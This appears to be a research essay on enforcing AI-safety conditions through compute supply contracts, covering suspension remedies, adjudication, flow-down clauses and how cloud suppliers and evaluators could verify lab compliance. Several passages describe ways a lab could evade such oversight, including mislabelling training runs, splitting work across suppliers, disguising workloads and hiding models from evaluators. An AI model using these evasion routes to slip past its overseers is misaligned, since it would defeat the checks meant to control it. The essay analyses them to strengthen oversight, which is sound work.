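Elon Musk's condition for SpaceX's compute, that Anthropic's AI must not engage in "actions that harm humanity", is too vague to give Anthropic much reason to change its behaviour, because Anthropic can't tell what would get it cut off. The condition could cover a crime that one user commits with Claude's help, or job losses, or only a catastrophe. It also gives Anthropic no time to fix a problem, and SpaceX would presumably decide whether harm had occurred. New York law, which governs many large cloud contracts, would stop a supplier from using such discretion arbitrarily or irrationally, but the supplier would still have a lot of latitude.

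A defined promise about evaluation might look like this:

> At least 30 days before offering a new model to anyone outside the company, the lab will give the appointed evaluator 20 working days' access to it, including a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. The lab breaches this clause if it misses that deadline, or if it offers the model before the evaluator certifies that it has had this access.

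Because this promise is so precise, a lab could keep it and still build something dangerous in a way that nobody foresaw. An emergency term can cover some of these cases. It could borrow the definition of catastrophic risk from the California and Illinois laws, and let the supplier act at once if the evaluator certifies that such a risk is imminent.

Cloud companies already use both precise and vague terms. Microsoft's licensing terms bar the use of Azure facial recognition by or for US police departments, and a violation may lead to immediate suspension. This restriction is precise because it is usually clear what counts as a police department. CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy*, by contrast, prohibits activities that are "deceptive or harmful to others", and CoreWeave decides in its "good faith discretion" whether a customer has broken the policy. The policy covers crime, abusive content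 and attacks on networks, but not how customers test or guard their models.

The *Acceptable Use Policy* of Akamai, which runs a large network for delivering web content, comes closer to a safety condition. It lets Akamai consider the customer's policies and processes for preventing prohibited activity when judging a violation. A safety condition could go further by making weak processes a breach in themselves.

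### What cloud contracts already allow

Most small customers accept a cloud company's standard terms. Frontier labs negotiate their own, and few of those contracts are public. Two exceptions are the neocloud CoreWeave's 2025 *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI and its 2025 *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, both of which it filed with the SEC with most of the day counts blacked out. The table compares the two agreements with the standard terms of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

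| Contract | Can the supplier suspend for misuse? | Time to cure | Can the supplier leave without a reason? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS, standard | yes, at once, if it "reasonably" determines there are grounds | 30 days | yes, on 30 days' notice |
| Google Cloud, standard | yes, 24 hours after a request to correct it, or at once in listed cases | 30 days | yes, on 30 days' notice |
| Microsoft, standard | yes, but only the minimum necessary part of the service | 60 days after suspension | no general right |
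| CoreWeave and Meta | yes, under the attached use policy | blacked out | no general right |
| CoreWeave and OpenAI | no | blacked out, and longer if OpenAI is working on a cure | no general right |

The standard terms give suppliers so much freedom that a safety condition would add little to their legal powers. AWS may suspend a customer whose use of its services poses a security risk to "any third party", which might already cover a lab whose agents break into other companies' systems. AWS can also change its standard agreement by posting a new version. A lab that has committed tens of billions of dollars is unlikely to accept terms like these.

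OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave shows how much protection a large customer can get. CoreWeave may suspend service only to obey a legal order or a regulator's binding demand, for agreed outages, for events outside its control, or for non-payment. If OpenAI uses the service unlawfully or breaks the acceptable-use policy, CoreWeave's only remedy is indemnity, which means OpenAI covers any resulting third-party claims against CoreWeave. The contract rules out termination on those grounds.

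A safety condition in OpenAI's acceptable-use policy would give CoreWeave no power over supply. For that, CoreWeave would need a separate promise whose breach counts as material, and a new ground for suspension. Meta accepted harsher terms. Any use that violates the policy breaches its contract, and if CoreWeave terminates because Meta hasn't cured a material breach, Meta owes the fees for the rest of the term, minus whatever CoreWeave earns from renting the servers to others.

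#### Notice and time to cure

A useful notice identifies the broken term, the evidence and what the lab must do to cure the breach. Thirty days is plenty of time to supply a missing document or allow a refused visit, but rebuilding a lab's defences against theft could take much longer. OpenAI's contract extends the cure period if the party in breach has started work, keeps using its best efforts, and can finish by a later deadline.

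A lab could exploit the same extension to release an untested model and do the paperwork afterwards. The contract should therefore require the lab to withhold or withdraw the model until it has cured the breach. Publishing a model's weights too early can't be cured, because nobody can recall the copies. AWS's terms allow immediate termination when a problem that justifies suspension can't be remedied. A safety condition needs a similar exception, though once the weights are public, the supplier can affect only the lab's next model.

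#### Who settles a dispute

Both CoreWeave contracts send disputes to the courts in New York, where a large commercial case can outlast the contract. Under British construction law, by contrast, either side can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally decides within 28 days. Both sides must obey the decision unless a court or arbitrator later reverses it.

This would suit a safety condition, because the supplier gets an answer in time to act on it and the lab keeps its right to a full hearing. The evaluator would establish what the lab did, and the adjudicator would decide whether that breached the contract. The supplier should have to wait for the adjudicator's decision before cutting existing capacity, except in an emergency.

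### Remedies in steps

The ordinary remedy for breach of contract is money to cover the other side's loss. That works badly here, because a missed evaluation costs the supplier almost nothing. A fixed fine isn't reliable either, since New York courts won't enforce a sum grossly out of proportion to the probable loss. The supplier must therefore rely mainly on its control over supply.

Full suspension is a blunt remedy. Under Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, a suspended project's workloads shut down and users lose access. Nebius' *Acceptable use policy* allows the neocloud to delete a customer's content without prior notice if the customer does something illegal, harmful or fraudulent. A provider that used such a term against a lab could delete model weights that the lab or an investigator might need.

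Cutting off compute that serves existing users also harms people who did nothing wrong. A clinic that drafts its letters with the lab's model can't make the lab admit an evaluator, and probably doesn't know whose data centre the model runs in. This harm also weakens the threat, because a supplier that would have to explain the outage to thousands of businesses will hesitate, and the lab knows it. Threats of smaller steps are more credible because the supplier can carry them out more easily.

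#### No new capacity

The supplier first stops accepting orders and holds back deliveries still due. Existing users lose only whatever improvement the new capacity would have brought. A chip supplier usually cannot go further than this.

#### A halt to new training runs

If the lab still refuses to comply, a cloud supplier can stop it from starting new training runs. This can hurt a lab badly without interrupting service to its customers. Anthropic, for example, spends far more on computing for research than on serving customers.

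The supplier may be unable to tell training from other work. CoreWeave, for example, is not allowed to look at OpenAI's data unless the law requires it, and may collect only statistics about how its own service performs. The contract can avoid this problem by designating some clusters for research and others for serving customers, so that the supplier can withdraw the research clusters without inspecting anything. The lab could move research onto the remaining clusters, but its customers would then get worse service. The supplier should also let the lab save its progress on a training run, because losing months of work would be a harsher penalty than intended.

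#### Termination, with time for users to move

Service can continue for a time after a contract is terminated. If either side ends OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave, CoreWeave must generally keep providing the service, for payment, during a transition period. Similarly, a seller that AWS removes from its online marketplace must normally keep serving existing subscribers for at least 90 days, on terms at least as good as before. A safety condition could give a lab's existing customers the same 90 days and bar the lab from signing up new customers.

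The order of the steps has to change when the danger comes from a model that people are already using, because protecting access to that model would leave the danger in place. The supplier should require the lab to withdraw the model but keep supplying enough capacity to run the lab's older ones. Microsoft's rule of suspending only the minimum necessary part would have the same effect, and it has already withdrawn particular services from an Israeli military unit while continuing to supply others.

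#### Restoring supply

Google Cloud lifts a suspension once the cause is resolved, but Google decides when that is. Under a safety condition, the evaluator should certify that the lab has fixed the problem, and the supplier should then restore service within a fixed time, such as 48 hours. The supplier can't do that if it has rented the capacity to someone else, so the contract should forbid reletting before termination.

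The contract must also settle who pays for suspended capacity. OpenAI owes nothing for service it doesn't receive during a suspension, unless its own breach was the sole cause of the legal or regulatory order that led to the suspension. In a safety dispute, the two companies may argue for months over whether there was a breach. Meanwhile, the lab could pay its fees into an escrow account held by a third party, and the winner of the dispute would get the money.

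### Passing the condition down the chain

A chip supplier with no contract with the lab needs a flow-down clause, which requires each buyer to include the same conditions in its own contracts with customers. Putting conditions on the first sale isn't enough, at least in the United States. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), a case about printer cartridges, the Supreme Court held that a company that sells a patented product cannot use patent law to control what later owners do with it. The company can still sue its own buyer for breaking a contract, so the contract for every sale or rental in the chain must include the conditions.

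The EU requires many exporters to write a clause of this kind. Article 12g of Regulation 833/2014, the main regulation on trade sanctions against Russia, covers aviation goods, jet fuel, firearms and a list of "common high priority items" that includes processors and memory chips. An exporter's contract must forbid the buyer to re-export these goods to Russia. According to the European Commission's *"No re-export to Russia" clause* (2024), exporters should not sell to a buyer outside the EU that refuses the term. Sales to public authorities and to buyers in listed partner countries, such as the United States, Japan and Switzerland, are exempt. The duty also applies to non-EU companies that export from the EU, according to Clifford Chance's *Guidance published on no re-export to Russia clauses* (2024).

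Exporters may choose their own wording, but the Commission offers a template in which the buyer promises:

- not to sell or re-export the goods to Russia, directly or indirectly
- to use its best efforts to keep resellers from defeating that promise
- to run a monitoring system that would detect resellers who do
- to report problems at once, and to supply information about compliance within two weeks of a request

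Breaking any of the first three promises counts as a material breach. The exporter may then seek remedies, including ending the contract and claiming a penalty set as a percentage of the contract's value or the price of the goods, whichever is higher. The exporter must also tell its national authority as soon as it learns of a breach, so it can't secretly excuse a valued customer.

The template doesn't oblige the buyer to put the same term in its own contracts, so it is not quite a flow-down clause. The Commission's earlier advice, from April 2022, went further and suggested barring buyers from reselling to anyone who had not made the same commitment and accepted liability for breaking it. A compute supplier would need this restriction as well as the template's monitoring and reporting duties. If every new owner accepted the same condition, the supplier wouldn't need a veto over each resale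 like the one in the Swiss re-transfer rules.

Each company in the chain would have a different job. A server maker doesn't know how a lab tests its models, so it can only include the clause, identify its buyer and report what it learns. The neocloud deals with the lab and can suspend service, so it would carry out the graded remedies. The chip supplier would also want to enforce the clause directly against the lab, but contracts often exclude enforcement by outsiders. Google Cloud's standard terms, for example, give outsiders no rights unless the agreement expressly grants them. The neocloud's contract with the lab would therefore have to name the chip supplier as entitled to enforce the clause.

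If Nvidia now told CoreWeave to stop serving OpenAI on safety grounds, CoreWeave would have to break its contract with OpenAI or defy its main chip supplier. A flow-down clause can therefore safely cover only chips whose capacity the neocloud has not yet promised to a lab. Nvidia should also penalise the neocloud only for failing to pass on or enforce the condition. Withholding chips because a lab misbehaved would hurt the neocloud's other customers and give the neocloud a reason to hide the lab's breach.

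### How drug makers tried to control resale

Drug makers have tried to keep their products from being used in American executions, often after the products had passed through several intermediaries. Hospira stopped making the anaesthetic sodium thiopental. It had planned to produce the drug in Italy but couldn't promise the Italian authorities that it could control distribution to the end user, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World. States then switched to pentobarbital, and the Danish company Lundbeck was the only licensed US maker of the injectable form.

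On 1 July 2011 Lundbeck announced that it would supply Nembutal only through a specialty pharmacy programme that refused orders from prisons in states that used lethal injection (PharmaTimes' *Lundbeck moves to stop use of Nembutal for executions in USA* (2011)). The Hindu reported that buyers had to sign a form stating that the drug was for their own use and that they would not redistribute it. Because Lundbeck had never sold directly to prisons, its chief executive said it "can't make guarantees", according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Pharmaceutical Company Restricts Access to Drug Used in U.S. Executions*.

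In 2016, Pfizer restricted sales of seven drugs to selected wholesalers, distributors and direct buyers, on condition that they did not resell them to prisons for lethal injections (Pfizer, 2016). Government buyers had to certify that they would use the drugs only for patient care and would not pass them on, according to BioSpace's *Pfizer Joins 24 Other Companies in Blocking Use of 7 Drugs*. The restrictions closed the last federally approved source of drugs for executions, but WHYY's *Pfizer says it's blocking use of drugs for lethal injections* predicted little immediate impact. By November 2017, the list had grown to thirteen drugs, and Pfizer was asking states to return their stocks for a full refund (Outsourcing-Pharma, *Pfizer demands return of drugs set for use in US lethal injections*, 2017).

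States found ways around the restrictions. Texas, Missouri and Georgia turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and don't depend on the manufacturer's distribution system. Many states passed laws hiding their suppliers' names, so a drug maker could no longer trace which distributor had sold its drugs to a prison. Some states changed the drug or the method, and Alabama began using nitrogen gas in 2024. Executions fell from 43 in 2011 to 20 in 2016, partly because states couldn't get drugs, but by 2025 they were back above 40. The restrictions seem to have delayed many executions without stopping states determined to carry them out.

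The courts gave mixed answers when companies tried to get drugs back or block their use:

- In Arkansas in April 2017, the distributor McKesson argued that the state had bought a Pfizer drug without revealing its purpose. A judge barred the state from using it, but the state supreme court lifted the order a day later and an execution went ahead that night.
- In Nevada in July 2018, the drug maker Alvogen won an order hours before an execution. The judge later extended it, finding that Alvogen was likely to show that the state had known of its resale restrictions when it bought the drug.
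- In Nebraska a month later, a federal judge refused a similar request from the drug maker Fresenius Kabi, and the execution took place.

These rulings are weak guides to a dispute between companies because they were urgent decisions about particular purchases, and because judges are reluctant to obstruct a state's criminal sentences. The Nevada case does suggest that a supplier is in a stronger position against a later buyer that knew of the restriction. A chip supplier could inform later buyers by publishing its condition and requiring every reseller to give the next buyer a copy.

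A restriction on new AI chips would be harder to avoid than one on drugs, because a lab can't order a leading chip from the equivalent of a compounding pharmacy. Chips already in circulation would be harder to control than drugs, since a lab can use the same chips for years, whereas a drug expires or runs out after one use. A neocloud also may not reveal who is using its chips. Nvidia's chip tracking may show where chips are, but not how carefully the lab using them tests its models. A refund offer like Pfizer's would recover few chips while compute is scarce, because holders could probably sell them for more than the refund.

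### A hypothetical missed evaluation

Suppose a lab pays a cloud supplier $1 billion a month and the contract has 24 months left. Research uses $600 million of that capacity each month, and serving customers uses the other $400 million. A month without the research capacity would cost the lab $1 billion in delayed sales, before counting any fees it saves. Other suppliers charge the same price, but the lab needs 90 days to move and the supplier needs 60 days to find a new tenant. Every month has 30 days.

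- On day 0, the lab is due to give the evaluator a version of its new model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. It offers only the ordinary version.
- On day 1, the evaluator certifies that it did not get the required access.
- On day 3, the supplier sends a notice giving the lab 30 days to provide it.
- On day 10, the lab asks the adjudicator to rule that the ordinary version is enough.
- On day 33, the time to cure runs out and the supplier stops taking new orders. The lab has no delivery due, so nobody loses money yet.
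- On day 38, the adjudicator provisionally rules for the supplier.
- On day 40, the supplier withdraws the research capacity and holds it in reserve. The lab pays the fee for it into escrow, and its customers notice nothing.
- On day 100, the lab still refuses. The supplier terminates the contract and begins looking for a tenant for the research capacity, but keeps serving the lab's customers for another 90 days.
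- On day 190, the lab finishes moving its customers and its research to another supplier.
- On day 300, an arbitration panel gives the final decision.

By then the supplier has gone without $3.2 billion in fees: $1.2 billion in escrow, $1.2 billion for research capacity left unused after termination, and $0.8 billion for customer capacity left unused after day 190. If the supplier was right, the lab owes it the full amount under a term like the one in Meta's contract; otherwise the supplier recovers none of it. The table shows each side's losses, excluding legal costs, and how much smaller they would be if the dispute ended sooner.

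| End of the dispute | If the supplier was right | If the supplier was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 38, before any cut | neither side loses | neither side loses |
| Day 70, after 30 days without research capacity | lab loses $1.0 billion, supplier nothing | lab loses $0.4 billion, supplier $0.6 billion |
| Day 300, after termination | lab loses $5.2 billion, supplier nothing | lab loses $2.0 billion, supplier $3.2 billion |

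Whether or not the supplier was right, the lab's loss on day 300 includes $5 billion in sales delayed by five months of missing research capacity. If the supplier was right, the lab also pays $0.8 billion for customer capacity it has vacated, but saves $0.6 billion in research fees between day 160, when a new tenant arrives, and day 190. If the supplier was wrong, the lab saves $3 billion in research fees.

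Letting the evaluator in would probably cost the lab a few million dollars, so the lab should give in by day 40 unless it fears what the evaluator will find. The supplier also has little financial reason to continue, because at best it breaks even, and it loses $3.2 billion if the panel disagrees with the adjudicator.

Those incentives change if the price of compute has risen 25 percent since the companies signed. The supplier would then earn about $4.4 billion more over the rest of the term by reletting the capacity at the new price. It could come out about $1.2 billion ahead even if the panel ruled against it.

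Damages might not correct this. Meta's contract excludes claims for lost profits and for "cover", the extra cost of buying a replacement elsewhere. New York courts sometimes set such limits aside for malicious conduct, but in a 1994 case involving Metropolitan Life, the state's highest court held that an exception for "willful acts" did not cover a breach motivated by financial self-interest. The clause should therefore make a supplier that terminates wrongly pay for the lab's replacement capacity. In this example, that payment would also be about $4.4 billion, which would cancel the supplier's gain and leave it with the original $3.2 billion loss.

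## Checking compliance

The missed evaluation in the example needed no investigation because the evaluator knew within a day that it had not received the model it was owed. Most breaches would be harder to notice. A lab could skip a test it had promised to run, label a forbidden training run as something else, or neglect its defences against theft, and its supplier would still get paid on time. The verification objection is that a lab can sign the safety condition and ignore it if its supplier can't tell a careful lab from a careless one.

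A supplier can often establish where chips are, and a cloud supplier can estimate how much computation they perform. But suppliers can't infer much from this information about whether a lab's safety practices are sound.

### What a cloud supplier can observe

A chip supplier knows what it sold and to whom, but after delivery it learns only what the buyer agrees to share. A cloud supplier can see much more because it runs the data centre. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what a cloud supplier can learn without reading a customer's code or data, drawing on suppliers' privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers. The paper mainly proposes that governments require cloud suppliers to keep records, verify customers' claims and enforce the rules, but it notes that a supplier could also put safety terms in its own contracts. The table summarises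 the paper's findings.

| Information | Does the supplier have it? | What it can show | Can the customer disguise it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name, address, payment details | yes | who the customer is | yes, much of it |
| Number and arrangement of chips, hours of use | yes | the most computation the customer could have run | hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between machines | yes | whether a job looks like training | partly, by running it less efficiently |
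| How busy each chip and its memory are | some suppliers do | a closer estimate of the computation | partly, by running it less efficiently |
| Code, data, training settings | no | which model, which data, which tests | the supplier doesn't look |

Billing records are the hardest evidence to fake. The supplier can use them to estimate a customer's total computation by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the hours of use and an assumed efficiency. Heim and colleagues calculated that a training run of 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips 90 days, at 34 percent of top speed. A customer renting 500 of them would need 30 years, so the supplier could safely ignore it. At the same rate per chip, SpaceX's Colossus 1, with its 220,000 GPUs, would need about 25 days. The supplier can therefore use billing records to rule out a large training run by a small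 customer, but not by a frontier lab, which always has enough chips for one.

The supplier has to infer what a frontier lab is doing with its chips from how the chips behave. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet. Serving customers involves much more internet traffic. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, a program trained on data about AI jobs identified which of ten types of model a job involved with 95 percent accuracy.

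They doubted that such results would carry over to a commercial data centre, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves under more uniform conditions. An accuracy of 95 percent is also too low to justify accusing a lab. Suppose a supplier screens 1,000 jobs, ten of which are forbidden training runs, with a program that is wrong 5 percent of the time. It will flag nine or ten of the forbidden runs and about 50 permitted jobs, so roughly five alarms in six will be false. An alarm is a reason to ask the lab for an explanation, and Heim and colleagues suggest having customers declare what their jobs are and following up when a declaration doesn't match the program's result.

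Telling training apart from serving customers has probably become harder since 2024. Labs now do a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Much of that work is generating answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. A lab can also split its work between suppliers so that none of them sees the whole. Anthropic has at least four large suppliers, so someone would have to combine their records. This would preferably be the evaluator, since the suppliers compete with one another.

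Cloud suppliers design their services and contracts to keep customers' code and data hidden, so a supplier can't tell which data a lab trained on or whether it ran a particular evaluation. Heim and colleagues hoped that "confidential computing" would eventually help. Many modern chips have a sealed area in which a customer can run a job and prove one fact about it, such as a test result, without revealing anything else. In 2024 nobody had fully validated this for commercial use. Even if it works, it proves only that the lab ran the test, which may have been a poor one.

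### What the lab's own records could add

More recent proposals start with checks inside the lab. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company log every job it runs, including the chip-hours used and details such as the type of work, the user and the model. An independent auditor would check the log, and the company would publish how it divides its compute. In the paper's illustration, a company normally uses 66 percent of its compute for research on making models more capable, and 20 percent during an agreed slowdown.

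Suppliers' bills would make such a log harder to falsify, because the hours in the log should add up to the hours billed. But the bills wouldn't expose a job that the lab had logged under the wrong heading. Even an honest lab needs to know what the headings mean. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way. In doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress. A contract that lets a supplier halt training needs a definition like this, because otherwise the lab could avoid a halt by calling its next training run a safety experiment.

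Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version of their scheme could not verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. With additional measures, they think, auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of total compute, the error would have come to about $600 million of Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026. At the roughly $3,800 a month that Anthropic paid SpaceX for each GPU under the June terms, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $680 million on H100s, and probably less on newer chips. So a log accurate to within 6 percent could still miss almost an entire run of that size every quarter.

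### Where the chips are

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. The results are for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls. Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025 and says it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The company will also continue post-shipment verification, checking at customers' sites that its products are still where they are permitted to be.

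This is a useful precedent because Nvidia is placing a continuing duty on buyers who already own their chips, and it evidently expects them to accept it. Nvidia also does its own site checks, which governments do in the arms trade. But it designed the programme to catch smugglers, and the programme covers frontier labs poorly. The 100,000 GPUs are fewer than half of those in Colossus 1 alone. The new requirement leaves out American neoclouds such as CoreWeave, general cloud companies in the United States, and the labs' own American sites.

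A buyer who wanted to divert chips could also take them offline or try to fool the tool. A chip that stops reporting is at least a warning, and a visit can then show whether it has broken down or been removed from the site. Such warnings are a better guide to where to visit than a list of names and addresses.

Knowing where chips are helps somewhat in checking a safety condition. If the condition covers all of a lab's compute, an evaluator needs to know about every site, and Nvidia's records could reveal one that the lab hadn't declared. The records can't show what the chips are being used for. A chip at a permitted site might be running hospital scheduling software or training an untested frontier model. Someone on another continent may also be renting it, which is why the Commerce Department has separate rules on remote access.

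### How much computation the lab runs

A contract could require an independent evaluation whenever a training run exceeds a fixed number of operations. State laws on frontier AI already use a threshold of 10^26, and a cloud supplier could roughly check from outside whether a run exceeds it. However, the number of operations is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied to the post that the strongest models, such as Fable and Mythos,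 could have used more, because the disclosure is only about "most" models. Still, a supplier that watched only for runs of 10^26 operations or more would have missed some models that advanced the frontier.

Labs keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models' scores on many different tests on a common scale and combined them with data on training compute. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a given capability takes C operations now, after t years it takes

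C / 6^t

The table applies this to a capability that took 10^26 operations in December 2025. The last column uses Heim and colleagues' figure of 60,000 H100s for 90 days.

| Date | Operations needed | Share of a 10^26 threshold | H100s needed for 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 100 percent | 60,000 |
| December 2026 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 17 percent | 10,000 |
| December 2027 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.8 percent | 1,700 |
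| December 2028 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 0.5 percent | 280 |

At this rate, the computation required halves every four to five months. The customer with 500 chips, who needed 30 years at the start, would need 50 days by December 2028. The supplier would have to monitor far more customers, and a frontier lab could do the same training on a small part of its cluster.

Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations since June 2026, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks a 10^26 rule alone can miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of gains at sixfold a year. California adopted 10^26 in September 2025, so by the end of 2026 the lower threshold would roughly restore the law's original reach, and by early 2028 it would need cutting again.

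The sixfold rate is an average over many skills and may not hold for a particular danger, such as help with making a pathogen. A lab that doesn't know the best methods will also need more compute than the table shows. The rate could also be too low. Outsiders have had to guess how much compute most leading models used, and Kaplan says public estimates for Claude have typically been too high. If the overestimates are worst for recent models, efficiency has improved faster than the published rate.

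A lab's total compute is an even weaker sign of capability. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Its suppliers could see the growth in their bills, but not how much of it had gone into any one model.

Labs have begun to discuss a better measure, pretraining loss, which indicates how well a model predicts text after its initial training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs set limits based partly on loss and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has caught up. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss also doesn't reflect anything a model gains from reinforcement learning, and a supplier couldn't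 measure it from outside because that requires running the model.

Compute records are still useful for checking whether a lab has halted work. If a contract sets aside certain clusters for research, the supplier can see whether they are idle. It can also notice three weeks of intense activity that matches no model the lab has declared, and report it to the evaluator.

### Whether the lab's safety practices are sound

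An evaluation takes little compute compared with training and looks like ordinary use of the model from outside. Some failures leave no trace in a supplier's records, such as a decision by managers to release a model despite a worrying test result. To detect such failures, an inspector has to see the model, the test results and the internal reports, and talk to the people who made the decision. METR's October 2026 review of OpenAI found gaps in how the company monitored its internal AI agents that a compute supplier could hardly have discovered from its own data.

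Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and let them see internal processes, systems and data about as fully as its own risk assessment teams do. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as how the company divides its compute. A supplier could require the same access from labs that have no such plan.

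The verification objection is therefore decisive when the supplier checks compliance alone, unless the condition covers only public facts, such as whether the lab has published a framework. The objection is much weaker when the condition puts an evaluator inside the lab. A determined lab might still deceive the evaluator, for instance by leaving a model off the list of systems it discloses. But it would then have to explain the computation that model used, which would appear in the supplier's records, and the lab doesn't control those.

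### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft has already had to decide, without looking at a customer's data, whether that customer was breaking its terms. In early 2025, after press reports that the Israeli military relied on its technology during the war in Gaza, the company reviewed the relationship and hired an outside firm to help. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that interviews with dozens of employees and a study of documents had produced no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. It acknowledged that it can't see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry runs in other companies' clouds.

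On 6 August The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud, Azure, to collect and analyse the content of millions of Palestinian phone calls a day (The National, *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review*, 2026). The system initially focused on the West Bank, and the reporters' sources included people from the unit, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*. Microsoft's standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, so the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

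The investigators did not open the customer's files either. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company never accesses customers' content in this type of investigation. The investigators studied Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence that supported parts of The Guardian's report, including information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

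Microsoft relied on similar evidence in May and September but reached opposite conclusions. The main difference was that by September, insiders had told reporters what to look for. Smith thanked The Guardian for information that Microsoft could not have obtained under its privacy commitments. A safety condition could make such tips more likely by giving the lab's employees a confidential way to reach the evaluator. It could also let a specific, credible press report trigger an inspection.

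Microsoft acted without establishing what the files contained. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* reports that the investigation ended in June 2026 with findings that matched the earlier ones, and that nobody had examined the data. Microsoft's standard terms gave it wide freedom to act on incomplete evidence. But a lab with a negotiated contract could take the matter to an adjudicator, and records of how much storage it used would prove very little about its safety practices.

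The investigation was also slow, with fifty days between The Guardian's report and Microsoft's decision. Within days of the report, Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon Web Services instead, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. A frontier lab couldn't leave so easily, because it would need to replace the chips as well as move the files, but it could delete evidence just as quickly. The contract should therefore require the lab to preserve its logs, test results and model versions as soon as an inquiry begins.

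Microsoft has since promised to look more closely before it signs national security contracts and to review compliance with its use policies periodically, according to Arab News' *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls following inquiry*. Regular reviews should make the company less dependent on newspapers to uncover violations, but reviewers will find little if they are allowed to look only at Microsoft's own records.

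### Reporting to a supplier that is also a rival

SpaceX and Google compete with Anthropic and could use what they learn while checking its compliance, a risk that didn't arise with Microsoft and Unit 8200, which weren't competitors. Even routine technical records are sensitive, and Heim and colleagues warn that some chip-level measurements could expose details of a customer's data. A cloud supplier needs some of these records to run the data centre, but it can restrict them to its operations staff and send the evaluator whatever the condition requires, without giving its AI division a copy.

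The evaluator will see far more valuable secrets, so it should send the supplier only a pass or a fail. METR worked under a similar restriction for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

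METR and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence, which had several plausible readings. A bare "pass" would hide this doubt, so the evaluator should also be able to answer "unable to determine" and to report that the lab withheld something the evaluator requested. If the contract treats withholding as a breach, the supplier can respond without learning what the lab withheld.

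Even a one-word result can reveal a lab's plans or capabilities to a rival. If a lab must submit each new model 30 days before release, a rival that sees a report on the submission learns that a launch is coming. If the lab fails a capability test, the rival learns that it has an unusually powerful model. The evaluator could avoid this by giving one overall result every quarter, but then a breach might go unreported for three months. A reasonable compromise is to report quarterly on routine duties and immediately on refused access, a release without the promised tests, or an imminent catastrophe. A report of an imminent catastrophe also needs more detail, because the supplier has to know which capacity to switch off.

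Secrecy also complicates the notice that starts the lab's time to cure, because the notice must identify the evidence as well as the broken term. The evaluator could write the notice and send the full version to the lab and the adjudicator. The supplier's copy would name only the term and the deadline.

The supplier may have to give up a customer worth billions of dollars because of an evaluator's one-word verdict. It could reasonably ask for a second evaluator, bound by the same duty of confidentiality, to repeat a random sample of the assessments. If the lab disputes a failure, the supplier's outside lawyers will have to see the evidence to argue the case. American courts often handle trade secrets this way, with orders that let a company's outside lawyers read a rival's documents but forbid them to share those documents with the company's engineers or executives.

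## Staying within competition law

Even a precise, easily checked safety condition can be illegal, depending on which companies agree on it. Competition law prohibits rivals from agreeing not to compete and dominant companies from shutting rivals out, and a safety condition could be used to disguise either.

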